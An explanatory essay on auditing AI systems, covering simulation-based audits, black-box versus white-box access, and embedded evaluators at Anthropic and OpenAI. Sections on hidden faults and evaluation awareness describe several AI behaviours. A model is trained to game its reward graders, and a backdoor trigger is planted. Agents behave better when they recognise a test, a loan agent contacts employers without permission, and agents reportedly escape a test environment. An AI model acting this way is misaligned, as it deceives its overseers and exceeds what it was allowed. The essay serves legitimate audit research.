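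In **resampling**, the analyst uses similar weights as probabilities for drawing respondents from the survey, picking some many times, until there are enough for a full population. Both methods preserve the combinations of characteristics that real people have, so they won't create impossible applicants, but they also can't add kinds of people the survey missed.

**Regression** generates new simulated people. Nicolaie, Füssenich and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing synthetic populations in the age of big data*, used it to build a synthetic Dutch population of 16.8 million for research on chronic disease. They started with each person's age, sex, region and type of area. Using real records, they fitted an equation that predicted the household's main source of income from those four facts, then drew a source at random according to the predicted probabilities. The next equation used the four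 facts and the source of income to predict household income, and later equations added education, smoking and disease in the same way. Only the equations and some basic counts left the secure system that held the real records, so researchers elsewhere could use the synthetic population without seeing anyone's data.

The synthetic population closely matched the real one on sources of income. The match was weaker for characteristics that came later in the sequence, because errors in earlier equations carry over into later ones. For example, 0.12% of the synthetic population had lung cancer, compared with 0.14% of the real one. The method also had trouble separating young people who had quit smoking from those who had never smoked.

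An analyst without a suitable survey can work from published totals alone. *PopSim* (Nguyen, Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2023) created simulated residents of Illinois from the 2020 census. For each resident, the program picks a city block with a probability proportional to its population, assigns a race according to the mix on that block, and chooses a random point within it. The study used these residents to audit access to public services in Chicago. Access to schools, hospitals and bus stops was more equal between racial groups than access to shared bicycles and urban trains. Unexpectedly, the study also found that white residents were at a significant disadvantage.

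They also checked the simulated populations against the census. For a version with 50,000 people, a test that compared averages found no significant difference in racial make-up, but a test that compared whole distributions did. Versions with 200,000 people or more passed both tests on race. An auditor who ran only the first test would have accepted a population that was too small.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding characteristics such as income by drawing them from the figures for each person's block. But if the bank's draw ignored race, the simulation would erase any difference in income between Black and white people living on the same block, and a credit model that relied on income would look fairer than it was.

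The bank also needs a population of loan applicants, who differ from residents as a whole. Applicants tend to need money, and some people who expect a refusal never apply. The bank's past applications are therefore a better starting point than the census, though they leave out people whom a new advertising campaign might attract.

### How a gap between groups can grow

In this invented example, the bank's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. A refusal lowers a person's chance of approval the following year by 20 percentage points, because they borrow elsewhere on worse terms and their credit record gets worse. The simulation has 100,000 people in each group, and all of them apply in both years.

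| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in year 1 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Refused in year 1 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Approved in year 2, after an approval | 36,000 (60% of 60,000) | 25,000 (50% of 50,000) |
| Approved in year 2, after a refusal | 16,000 (40% of 40,000) | 15,000 (30% of 50,000) |
| Total approved in year 2 | 52,000 (52%) | 40,000 (40%) |

The gap grows from 10 points to 12 because more people in group B are refused, even though the model has not changed and a refusal does the same harm in both groups. Neither a test of one year's decisions nor a matched-pair test would show this.

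The bank might not notice the change in its own records either. If refused applicants never reapplied, the approval rates among those who did apply would stay at 60% and 50%, so the recorded gap would remain 10 points while a growing number of people went without loans.

The third-year results depend on how long the harm from a refusal lasts. If a refusal affects only the following year, the approval rates become 50.4% and 38%, a gap of 12.4 points, and the gap eventually settles at 12.5. If each refusal does permanent damage, the rates fall to 42.4% and 28%, and the gap reaches 14.4 points. The bank cannot determine from the credit model which assumption is right; it needs evidence about how refusals affect people.

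The 20-point figure is equally uncertain, so the bank should try others. The table shows the result in year 2.

| Fall in next year's chance after a refusal | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 10 points for everyone | 56% | 45% | 11 points |
| 20 points for everyone | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| 30 points for everyone | 48% | 35% | 13 points |
| 20 points for A, 10 for B | 52% | 45% | 7 points |
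| 10 points for A, 20 for B | 56% | 40% | 16 points |

If refusals hurt both groups equally, the gap grows, and the exact size of the harm makes little difference. If they hurt group A more, the gap can shrink. The bank should therefore spend its research budget on finding out whether the harm differs between groups before it tries to estimate the average harm precisely.

The size of the simulated population also affects how precise the results are. With only 1,000 people in each group, the gap in year 2 would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, enough to hide the 2-point increase. With 100,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. But simulating more people reduces only the random variation, so it wouldn't correct the results if the 20-point assumption were wrong.

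### Housing advertisements and foster care

There is little direct evidence for microsimulation as a way to audit AI. The most explicit proposals and studies use related methods and tend to leave out either the real system or the representative population. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes two audits that used parts of the method. In 2016, Lum and Isaac used police records and a synthetic population to check PredPol, a predictive policing model, for racial bias. In 2023, the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net could not query the algorithm that the family allowance fund used to detect fraud, so it built a replica and tested that on simulated typical cases.

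Benthall and colleagues apply their proposal to housing advertisements. US law forbids advertisers to deny people information about housing because of their race. Until 2019, Facebook let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from users' activity. Facebook changed its practices after the US housing department charged it with discrimination and other plaintiffs sued, but no court ruled on whether the targeting had been illegal.

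An auditor would first measure how strongly the advertising system targets people by race, location and social status, perhaps by using fake user profiles. The auditor would then add these measurements to an agent-based model of where people choose to live. This model would build on one by Thomas Schelling, in which households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. If there are two groups and each household wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be from its own group, about 75% of neighbouring pairs end up being from the same group. Mild preferences can therefore produce strong segregation, and a small bias in advertising might do the same.

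The adapted model could show whether targeting by social status alone would increase racial segregation. That would be useful to a regulator, because a ban on targeting by race would still allow targeting by status. However, Benthall and colleagues had only designed the model and had no results. They also expected disputes over its assumptions, since landlords, advertisers and tenants would each benefit from different ones.

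In *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System*, Du, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) simulated what would happen if New York let an algorithm decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A county in Pennsylvania already used such a tool to advise staff. A 2018 federal law encourages states to keep children out of foster care, so a tool that put more children into care would work against it.

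Du and colleagues used a system dynamics model, which mainly tracks how many people move between stages and does not follow each person throughout. In the model, staff decide whether to investigate a report, an investigator decides whether the concern is justified, and some children then enter care. Du and colleagues estimated admissions and lengths of stay from federal records for 2000 to 2017, and found two distinct kinds of stay, short and long. Among white children admitted at age 10, the median short stay was 10 days and the median long stay was 680 days. For Black children admitted at the same age, the medians were 9 and 804 days.

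The researchers did not have the Pennsylvania tool, so they trained a simple substitute on invented profiles of children. They ran it under three assumptions about how easily it could tell children who would have long stays from those who would have short ones. The number of children in care rose in all three cases, and it rose most when the substitute could most easily tell the two groups apart. Better predictions therefore made the outcome worse by the standards of the 2018 law.

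The simulation's assumptions help explain this. The federal records cover only children in care, so Du and colleagues had to guess what happened to the others. They assumed that staff investigate 70% of reports about children who would have long stays, and that investigators find 70% of those justified. Out of 100 such reports, 49 children would therefore enter care. If a tool recognised all 100 and sent them for investigation, 70 would enter care. This assumes investigators would find the additional cases justified just as often. If staff had been turning away the weaker cases, the true increase would be smaller.

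The substitute tool also made every decision about which reports to investigate, whereas the designers of the original meant it to assist people. The study is therefore a good reason to check for this effect before introducing such a tool, but it is not a forecast of what the Pennsylvania tool would do in New York.

### Simulated users on social media

A researcher can also send simulated people into the real system. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for the algorithms that choose what social media users see. Automated accounts, known as sock puppets, behave like users and record the platform's recommendations. Such audits are expensive and hard to repeat, so Srba and colleagues suggest building a shared statistical model of users, content and behaviour to help auditors design realistic accounts for any platform.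 *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends audits with simulated users to check whether platforms comply with the EU's Digital Services Act.

KInIT's *D2.1 Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026), a report from the Slovak institute behind the project, describes a first version of the statistical model. The program draws a user's age group, gender and region from a platform's overall percentages, then assigns suitable habits, such as time spent on the platform each day. The percentages are the weak point because TikTok twice rejected the institute's requests for research data and later offered only restricted access, so the most useful sources were marketing blogs.

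Language models can make the simulated users more flexible. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts with assigned interests, all posing as Americans aged 18 to 24. GPT-4.1 used each video's description and audio transcript to classify whether the video matched the account's interest. The accounts watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

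In one part of the audit, 32 accounts, eight per topic, began by watching videos on a single divisive topic. They then also watched any cooking videos that TikTok recommended. The table shows the total number of videos on the original topic that each group of eight received over 15 days.

| Original topic | Videos recommended on that topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theories | 735 |
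| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking gradually took over the feeds of all accounts except the politics ones. Pecher and colleagues interpret this as TikTok steering users away from topics associated with misinformation. Popularity alone does not seem to explain it, since vaccination and US politics had similarly popular hashtags. But the accounts liked and bookmarked every cooking video they saw, so TikTok may partly have been responding to an interest the researchers had given the accounts.

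Four more accounts watched political videos from both sides equally. TikTok showed them mostly videos opposing right-wing politics, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days. This contradicts several earlier studies, which found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that events in the United States at the time may have affected the result.

The audit observed a real platform, unlike the studies by Benthall and colleagues and by Du and colleagues. It is still not a full microsimulation, because the accounts did not represent TikTok's users and the results can't be added up to estimate what Americans see.

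It is also unclear how much the accounts resembled real people. Pecher and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos they had labelled by hand. It identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the video's position on it at least 90% of the time. This shows that the model could tell what a video was about, but not that a person with the same interest would watch it, let alone like and bookmark it, since few people bookmark everything they enjoy.

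KInIT has built a more ambitious version in which a language model plays a character, such as a teenager who enjoys gaming and comedy and skips political videos. The model decides what the character does with each video and gives a short reason. So far it considers each video separately, so the character can watch 20 cooking videos in a row without getting bored. KInIT describes this as a proof of concept and has not reported a comparison with real users.

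For a proper comparison, researchers would give the language model descriptions of people who had agreed to share their viewing records, then check whether it skipped and liked the same videos as each person did. Matching the overall average would not be enough, because an audit whose simulated users were all close to average would miss the people with unusual habits, who may be the most likely to end up with an extreme feed.

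### Errors in the population

An audit can give the wrong result if its synthetic population differs from the real one. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone with a gap in their income, and that 10% of group A and 20% of group B have one. The groups are the same size, so 15% of people overall have a gap. A synthetic population could match that 15% but spread the gaps evenly between the groups. The audit would then show equal refusal rates, when the model actually refuses group B twice as often as group A.

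Zaccour and colleagues tested how much flawed data distort an audit's results. They trained models to predict reoffending among about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia, and health insurance coverage among about 222,000 people in New York. They measured the racial gap in each model's predictions using good data, then repeated the audit with worse data. To test synthetic data, they used four programs to imitate the real records and created 100 datasets with each. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary of the research, reports that synthetic data tended to hide disparities, making the models look less biased than they were.

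Small samples of real data caused problems too. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 pointed to bias against the wrong group.

Summary tables worked much better. An organisation can count a model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group, add a little random noise to protect individuals' privacy, and publish the totals. With more than 5,000 people, Zaccour and colleagues could calculate the racial gap reliably from such tables even with strong privacy protection. If the bank only wants to know the gap in this year's decisions, it should use real totals rather than a simulation. A synthetic population is worth the added risk for questions that real records can't yet answer, such as how a new model would affect people over several years.

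Analysts can reduce the risk by checking the combinations that matter for the audit as well as the totals. The bank should compare the share of people with income gaps within each group in the synthetic and real data, and do the same for debts and repayment history. It could also run the credit model on its real past applicants and their synthetic equivalents. If either group's approval rate differs noticeably between the two runs, the synthetic population is not good enough for this model, even if it closely matches the census.

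### A second black box

Adding detail to a simulation can make it harder to understand. Anagnostopoulos and Romano (2020), in *Trusting a black box*, point out that people can understand each part of an agent-based model, such as the size of households, and still not know why the whole produces a particular result. A small change to the starting conditions may also change the results a great deal. The problem caused public confusion during the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials used such models to compare lockdowns with milder measures. People most need an explanation when a simulation's results are surprising, which is also when simulations are most valuable.

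They suggest explaining simulations with LIME, a technique for explaining AI models after the fact. LIME can show which assumptions mattered most near a particular starting point, but its explanations can mislead for simulations, as they can for AI models.

A better precaution is to keep the simulation small. The two-year example needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and anyone who doubts the 20-point assumption can replace it. The bank should add house prices, competing lenders or a recession only if it has reason to think they would change the conclusion. Lack of knowledge limits how complex a simulation can be in any case. The National Academies, which advise the US government, found that microsimulation had largely failed to fulfil Orcutt's early hopes, partly because researchers did not know enough about the behaviour they were trying to simulate.

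If a simulation has many uncertain assumptions, the analyst can vary them systematically. In 1957, Orcutt recommended changing the values, recording the results, and fitting a simple equation that shows how much each assumption matters. The analyst should vary assumptions together as well as singly, as with the circumstances in a scenario. Benthall and colleagues advise regulators to rely on conclusions that hold across a wide range of assumptions rather than on a single estimate.

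### Checking a simulation against what happened

Calibration means adjusting a simulation's assumptions until its results match known data. For example, if the bank has five years of records, it could adjust the assumed harm from a refusal until the simulated approval rates match the real ones. But several sets of assumptions may fit the same history, so a good fit does not show that any of them is right. A stricter check is to calibrate on the first four years and then predict the fifth.

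Du and colleagues similarly used data up to 2017 to predict the number of children in foster care in each month of the 2018 financial year. The correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.98 for both Black and white children, and 0.78 for the share of children in care who were Black. The high correlations don't show that the predicted numbers were accurate, because a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Predictions that were always 20% too high could still have a correlation of 1. The prediction was also easier because long stays last about two years, so many of the children in care in 2018 were already there in 2017.

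The more serious limitation is that they could check the simulation only for the existing system. New York had not introduced the algorithm, so they had no real outcomes to compare with the simulation of its effects, which mattered most. Most audits done before a system goes into use will have the same limitation. The best remedy is to introduce the system on a small scale and compare the results with the simulation before expanding it.

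The bank could write down its forecast of 52% and 40% and wait a year. Suppose the real rates turned out to be 58% and 49%. Refusing 40% of group A would have lowered the group's rate by 2 points, so each refusal would have lowered a person's chance by about 5 points. The same calculation gives 2 points per refusal for group B. Both effects are far below the 20 points the bank assumed, and the gap between the groups would have narrowed to 9 points instead of growing.

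Before accepting those new estimates, the bank would have to consider other explanations. The economy might have improved, different people might have applied, or the vendor might have updated the model. The bank can test for an update by resubmitting last year's applications unchanged and checking whether the decisions change.

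## What behavioural tests miss, and what deeper access adds

The bank can resubmit last year's applications to find out whether its vendor has changed the credit model, but this won't show whether the model has had a fault all along. Input-output tests, scenarios and microsimulation can all miss the same fault, and an auditor may need more than black-box access to find it.

### Faults that can survive every test

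Behavioural tests can miss a fault that has a very rare trigger. Suppose a dishonest employee of the vendor altered the training data so that the model approves anyone who asks to borrow exactly £7,413. Security researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor. If one genuine applicant in a million asks for that amount, a random sample of 3,000 applications has about a 0.3% chance of including one. A test that found no failures would correctly show that they are rare in ordinary use, but the employee's friends could enter the figure every time they applied. A scenario would reveal the backdoor only if its author chose that amount, and a microsimulation draws its applicants from the same ordinary population, in which the amount is rare.

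Access to the weights makes the search for triggers more efficient. A small colour image can consist of 150,000 numbers, and an auditor with black-box access needs about 150,000 queries to learn how a tiny change to each one would affect the output. An auditor with the weights can compute all these effects in one pass, and can repeat the calculation to move towards inputs that cause failures. This search may still miss a trigger as isolated as £7,413, because the model's normal behaviour at £7,412 doesn't indicate that a trigger is nearby.

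A model can also reach right answers for the wrong reasons, like Kroll's hypothetical credit model that judged borrowers by their clothes. Such a model can do well even on past applicants left out of its training data, because clothing correlates with creditworthiness among them too.

Test data can share the faults of the training data. Suppose 1,000 older customers took out loans and 950 repaid them, but clerks failed to record 100 of the repayments because those arrived by cheque. The records show 150 defaults instead of 50. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would score 100% on a test drawn from them, even though it labelled 100 reliable customers as defaulters. A larger test from the same records would give the same score. To find the fault, the bank would have to learn how the clerks recorded payments, or collect new data.

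Finally, a system may behave differently during an audit. The bank's loan agent might normally contact employers without permission, but ask first when an employer's email address looks invented for a test. Or the vendor might recognise the bank's audit account and route its requests to a more cautious model.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues opened the current debate about access in 2024. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced models could do little more than query them and read some documentation. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

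They argue that auditors who can only send queries have to guess which inputs matter, so their results depend on those guesses. These auditors also can't study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, they may not be able to tell whether the model learned to refuse or a separate filter blocked its answer. If it was the filter, someone who gets around it could obtain the instructions.

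White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. If a small amount of extra training brings out a dangerous ability, the model probably had most of what it needed already, and its earlier refusals showed only that it was not using that ability. Outside-the-box access lets auditors trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer, as with the unrecorded cheques.

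Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result is weaker evidence when the auditor could only send queries. This is sensible even if one rejects the rest of their argument. Their paper mainly describes which techniques each kind of access makes possible. It doesn't measure how much better the resulting audits are, and Cen and Alur, who argue for black-box access as a minimum, don't settle this either.

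### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested what deeper access adds. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to give whatever answers it predicted the automated graders used in training would score highly, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

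*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as evidence on the value of access. The game is good evidence that deeper access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but four teams are too few to show how often it will. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the result does not show which they needed. Unlike the teams, an auditor of a real model wouldn't know that there was anything to find.

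### Changing a concept inside the model

Deeper access may also improve an ordinary bias test. A matched-pair test changes a word, such as "Mr" to "Ms", but a language model can infer gender from many other words. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the concept of gender inside the model instead. They used 1,000 real loan profiles from a German dataset, and their method had four steps:

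1. Find the concept. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave it sentences full of gender stereotypes and measured how the activations differed between those the model treated as feminine and those it treated as masculine. The difference is a steering vector, a direction in the activations that stands for gender.
2. Remove it. They gave the model a loan profile with the gender marked "unknown" and took out any gender signal that remained.
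3. Put it back in measured amounts. They added the steering vector at strengths from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), in steps of 0.2.
4. Measure the effect. They fitted a straight line to the model's probability of calling the applicant a bad credit risk. The slope of the line is the bias score.

In symbols, the second and third steps replace the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*

where *v* is the steering vector, *u* is the same vector scaled to a length of one, *ρ* is the amount of gender signal already present and *λ* is the chosen strength. A model that ignored gender would give a slope close to zero.

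The table compares this method with two black-box tests. One stated the applicant's gender, and the other instead gave the applicant a first name that Americans give almost entirely to girls or almost entirely to boys. The scores are in percentage points, and a negative score means the model rated women as better risks than men.

| Model | Black-box, gender stated | Black-box, gendered names | White-box |
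|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

An auditor who tested Llama-3.1-8B only by stating the gender would probably have passed it. The white-box score suggested a larger bias, and testing with names then confirmed it in the model's behaviour. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the test that stated the gender showed a bias in the opposite direction to the other two. For Qwen2.5, all three tests roughly agreed, so the white-box test added little.

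The white-box score measures a rate of change as the researchers push the model towards femininity, while the other scores measure a gap between two groups of applicants, so 5.1 does not mean "seven times as biased" as 0.7. The bias also shrank when the researchers included less distinctive names. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 with the addition of names that were at least 90% female or at least 90% male.

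Steering a model's activations might disturb more than gender. To check, the researchers measured how much of the variation in the credit ratings came from other facts, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

The method was less convincing in a second task, in which models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one spoken sentence. Steering Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, towards the concept of a Black speaker raised its conviction score by 19.7 points, but a steering vector made from different texts raised it by only 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models tested were instead 6 to 15 points less likely to convict a Black defendant than a white one, perhaps because their developers had trained them to be careful when a prompt mentions race. The researchers did not run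 the confirming test with names on this task, so it's unclear which result better predicts how the models would treat real defendants.

### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access for three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it learned from.

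In the first audit, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second tested whether a supplier had answered honestly. A dishonest supplier received one input but reported the model's answer to a similar input that the model had classified differently. The bank, for example, might ask about a refused applicant and receive the decision for a near-identical applicant who was approved. These two audits used over 3,000 small models built by the researchers. The third audit tested whether the probe could detect lies told by four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

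For the second and third audits, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | Effect of more data | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two groups | Average error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, with a large enough probe | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
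| Substituted answers | None if the probe sees only the model's decisions | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies by language models | Score rises by about 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | Score rises by about 0.13 with the first internal layer, then hardly at all |

The gap between men and women is a property of the outputs, so if the bank wants to measure it, it should ask its vendor for more queries before it asks for the weights. More queries will not help detect substituted answers, because the supplier chooses answers that look plausible, and an auditor who sees only decisions cannot tell them from the real ones.

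More data could partly make up for less access when detecting lies. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. A company that won't share its whole model could give an auditor most of the benefit by revealing the layer closest to the output. Making the probe 25 times larger never raised the score by more than 0.035.

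The high scores came from testing the probes on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model falsely denying it knew the answer to a dangerous question, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind it was close to chance. Training on more data often lowered scores on new kinds of lie, probably because the probes learned details specific to the original lies. Auditors are most interested in lies that nobody asked the model to tell, so a probe's laboratory score is weak evidence of its value in an audit.

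Other audit methods might do better with the same resources. The study also did not test access to weights or training data, which the successful teams in the auditing game had. Its figures are therefore best used to compare resources, not to predict how well a particular audit will do.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Clues that can reveal the test may include a simulated company with too few employees, emails that all arrive at convenient moments, or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. A model that has learned to behave well in tests may then behave better than it would in real work.

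Frontier models sometimes write that they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did in 89% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios. That figure depends on how convincing the scenarios were, so it is not a general rate for frontier models. Counting such statements may miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. The statements can also be wrong, as Claude Mythos 5's were about the software maintainer.

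Suppose the bank's loan agent leaks private information in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. It classifies 90% of tests and 1% of real tasks as tests. The tester will see leaks in 0.5% of test runs (10% × 5%), but they will occur in about 5% of real tasks (99% × 5%). Running more tests would only make the 0.5% estimate more precise.

The rule of three fails for the same reason. If the agent recognised 2,700 of 3,000 clean tests, only 300 show how it behaves when it believes a task is real, and the upper limit on its failure rate in such tasks rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognised all 3,000, the tests can't set an upper limit for such tasks. Discarding the runs in which the agent mentioned a test doesn't solve this, because it may have recognised others without saying so.

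With deeper access, auditors can check a model's full written reasoning for signs that it has identified a possible test. In principle, they could also look for a steering vector that represents "this is a test", weaken it and see whether the model behaves worse. However, a vector built from obvious tests might not capture the model's response to subtle ones, just as the lie probes did poorly on unfamiliar lies. Records of real use are a more direct check because they show what the model did outside staged tests, but they don't cover situations that have not yet happened.

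### Suppliers that mislead auditors

The supplier itself can also make a system look better than it is. The simplest way is to recognise the auditor's account and send its queries to a safer model, or through a filter that ordinary customers don't get. If the supplier knows the test questions, it can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

A vendor can mislead an auditor with genuine records. Suppose the bank's model approved 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The vendor hands over 500 records for each group, choosing 275 approvals and 225 refusals each time. Both approval rates in the sample are 55%, which hides the 10-point gap. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can release poor data to appear cooperative while hiding disparities.

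An auditor has several ways to check:

- Choose the records. An auditor who draws a random sample from the complete database leaves the supplier no chance to select. The auditor should also compare the number of records with another source, such as the bank's accounts, in case some are missing.
- Query as a customer. The bank could send the same 500 applications through its audit account and its everyday account. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, any difference means that the vendor treats the accounts differently or updated the model in between. For language models, the auditor has to compare patterns of answers.
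- Ask for a fingerprint. The supplier can compute a short code from the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters them. An inspector with access to the supplier's servers can later check that the model serving customers has the same code as the audited one. The code won't reveal a filter added around the model.
- Look inside. Goyal and colleagues found that internal activations helped to expose substituted answers. A supplier could fake these too, but it is harder to invent many layers of consistent numbers than to change one decision.

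Companies can obstruct some of these checks. Zaccour and colleagues give the example of the group AlgorithmWatch, which abandoned its study of Instagram's algorithm under pressure from Meta, Instagram's owner.

No current audit can rule out determined deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies, and auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and recommend the lowest as a baseline and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance because the supplier has changed the model.

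### Reasons for caution about deeper access

Techniques for reading a model's internals are still immature. Steering vectors rest on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations, but researchers have found features that do not fit this pattern. Even a good steering vector does not show which words in an application caused a refusal, so it would not help the bank explain the refusal to the applicant.

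Internal findings also need confirmation from behaviour, because a model can represent gender internally without using it to decide who gets a loan. Cyberey and colleagues note that much earlier research located biased associations inside models without showing that they affected decisions. Their own credit result is persuasive because the test with names confirmed it. An auditor could sensibly use the internals to decide what to test and the outputs to decide whether there is a problem.

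Every outsider with access to a model is another target for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If it had held copies of unreleased models, a successful attack could have been far more serious.

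This is a reason to control access carefully, for example by letting auditors run any analysis on the company's own machines without copying the model. It is a weaker reason to limit auditors to queries, because queries leak information too. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used queries to extract training data, work out a model's characteristics or train an imitation.

Auditors also need the skill to use deep access well. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests that depend on inside access are hard to repeat because nobody without the same access can rerun them. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators with a lot of access and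 a larger number with less access but more independence. The two groups can check each other, so there is little reason to rely on only one.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders could expect little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

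Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model before release could not have prevented this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. For example, an auditor can't learn from a model's outputs whether the company monitors all of its internal use of the model.

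In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for someone else. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions.

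OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
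|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed rules | A handful of models with their full written reasoning; selected internal tests; past transcripts |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of tests |
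| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, including the limits on the work | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what changed with more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October under the earlier terms, which gave them less access. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

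In November, METR published two assessments based on much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, an unwelcome conclusion that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

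Readers can't easily check that conclusion, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they are taking on trust.

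The OpenAI pilots give narrower access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the promise unmet.

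Some of the terms protect Transluce's independence. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings. Even so, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

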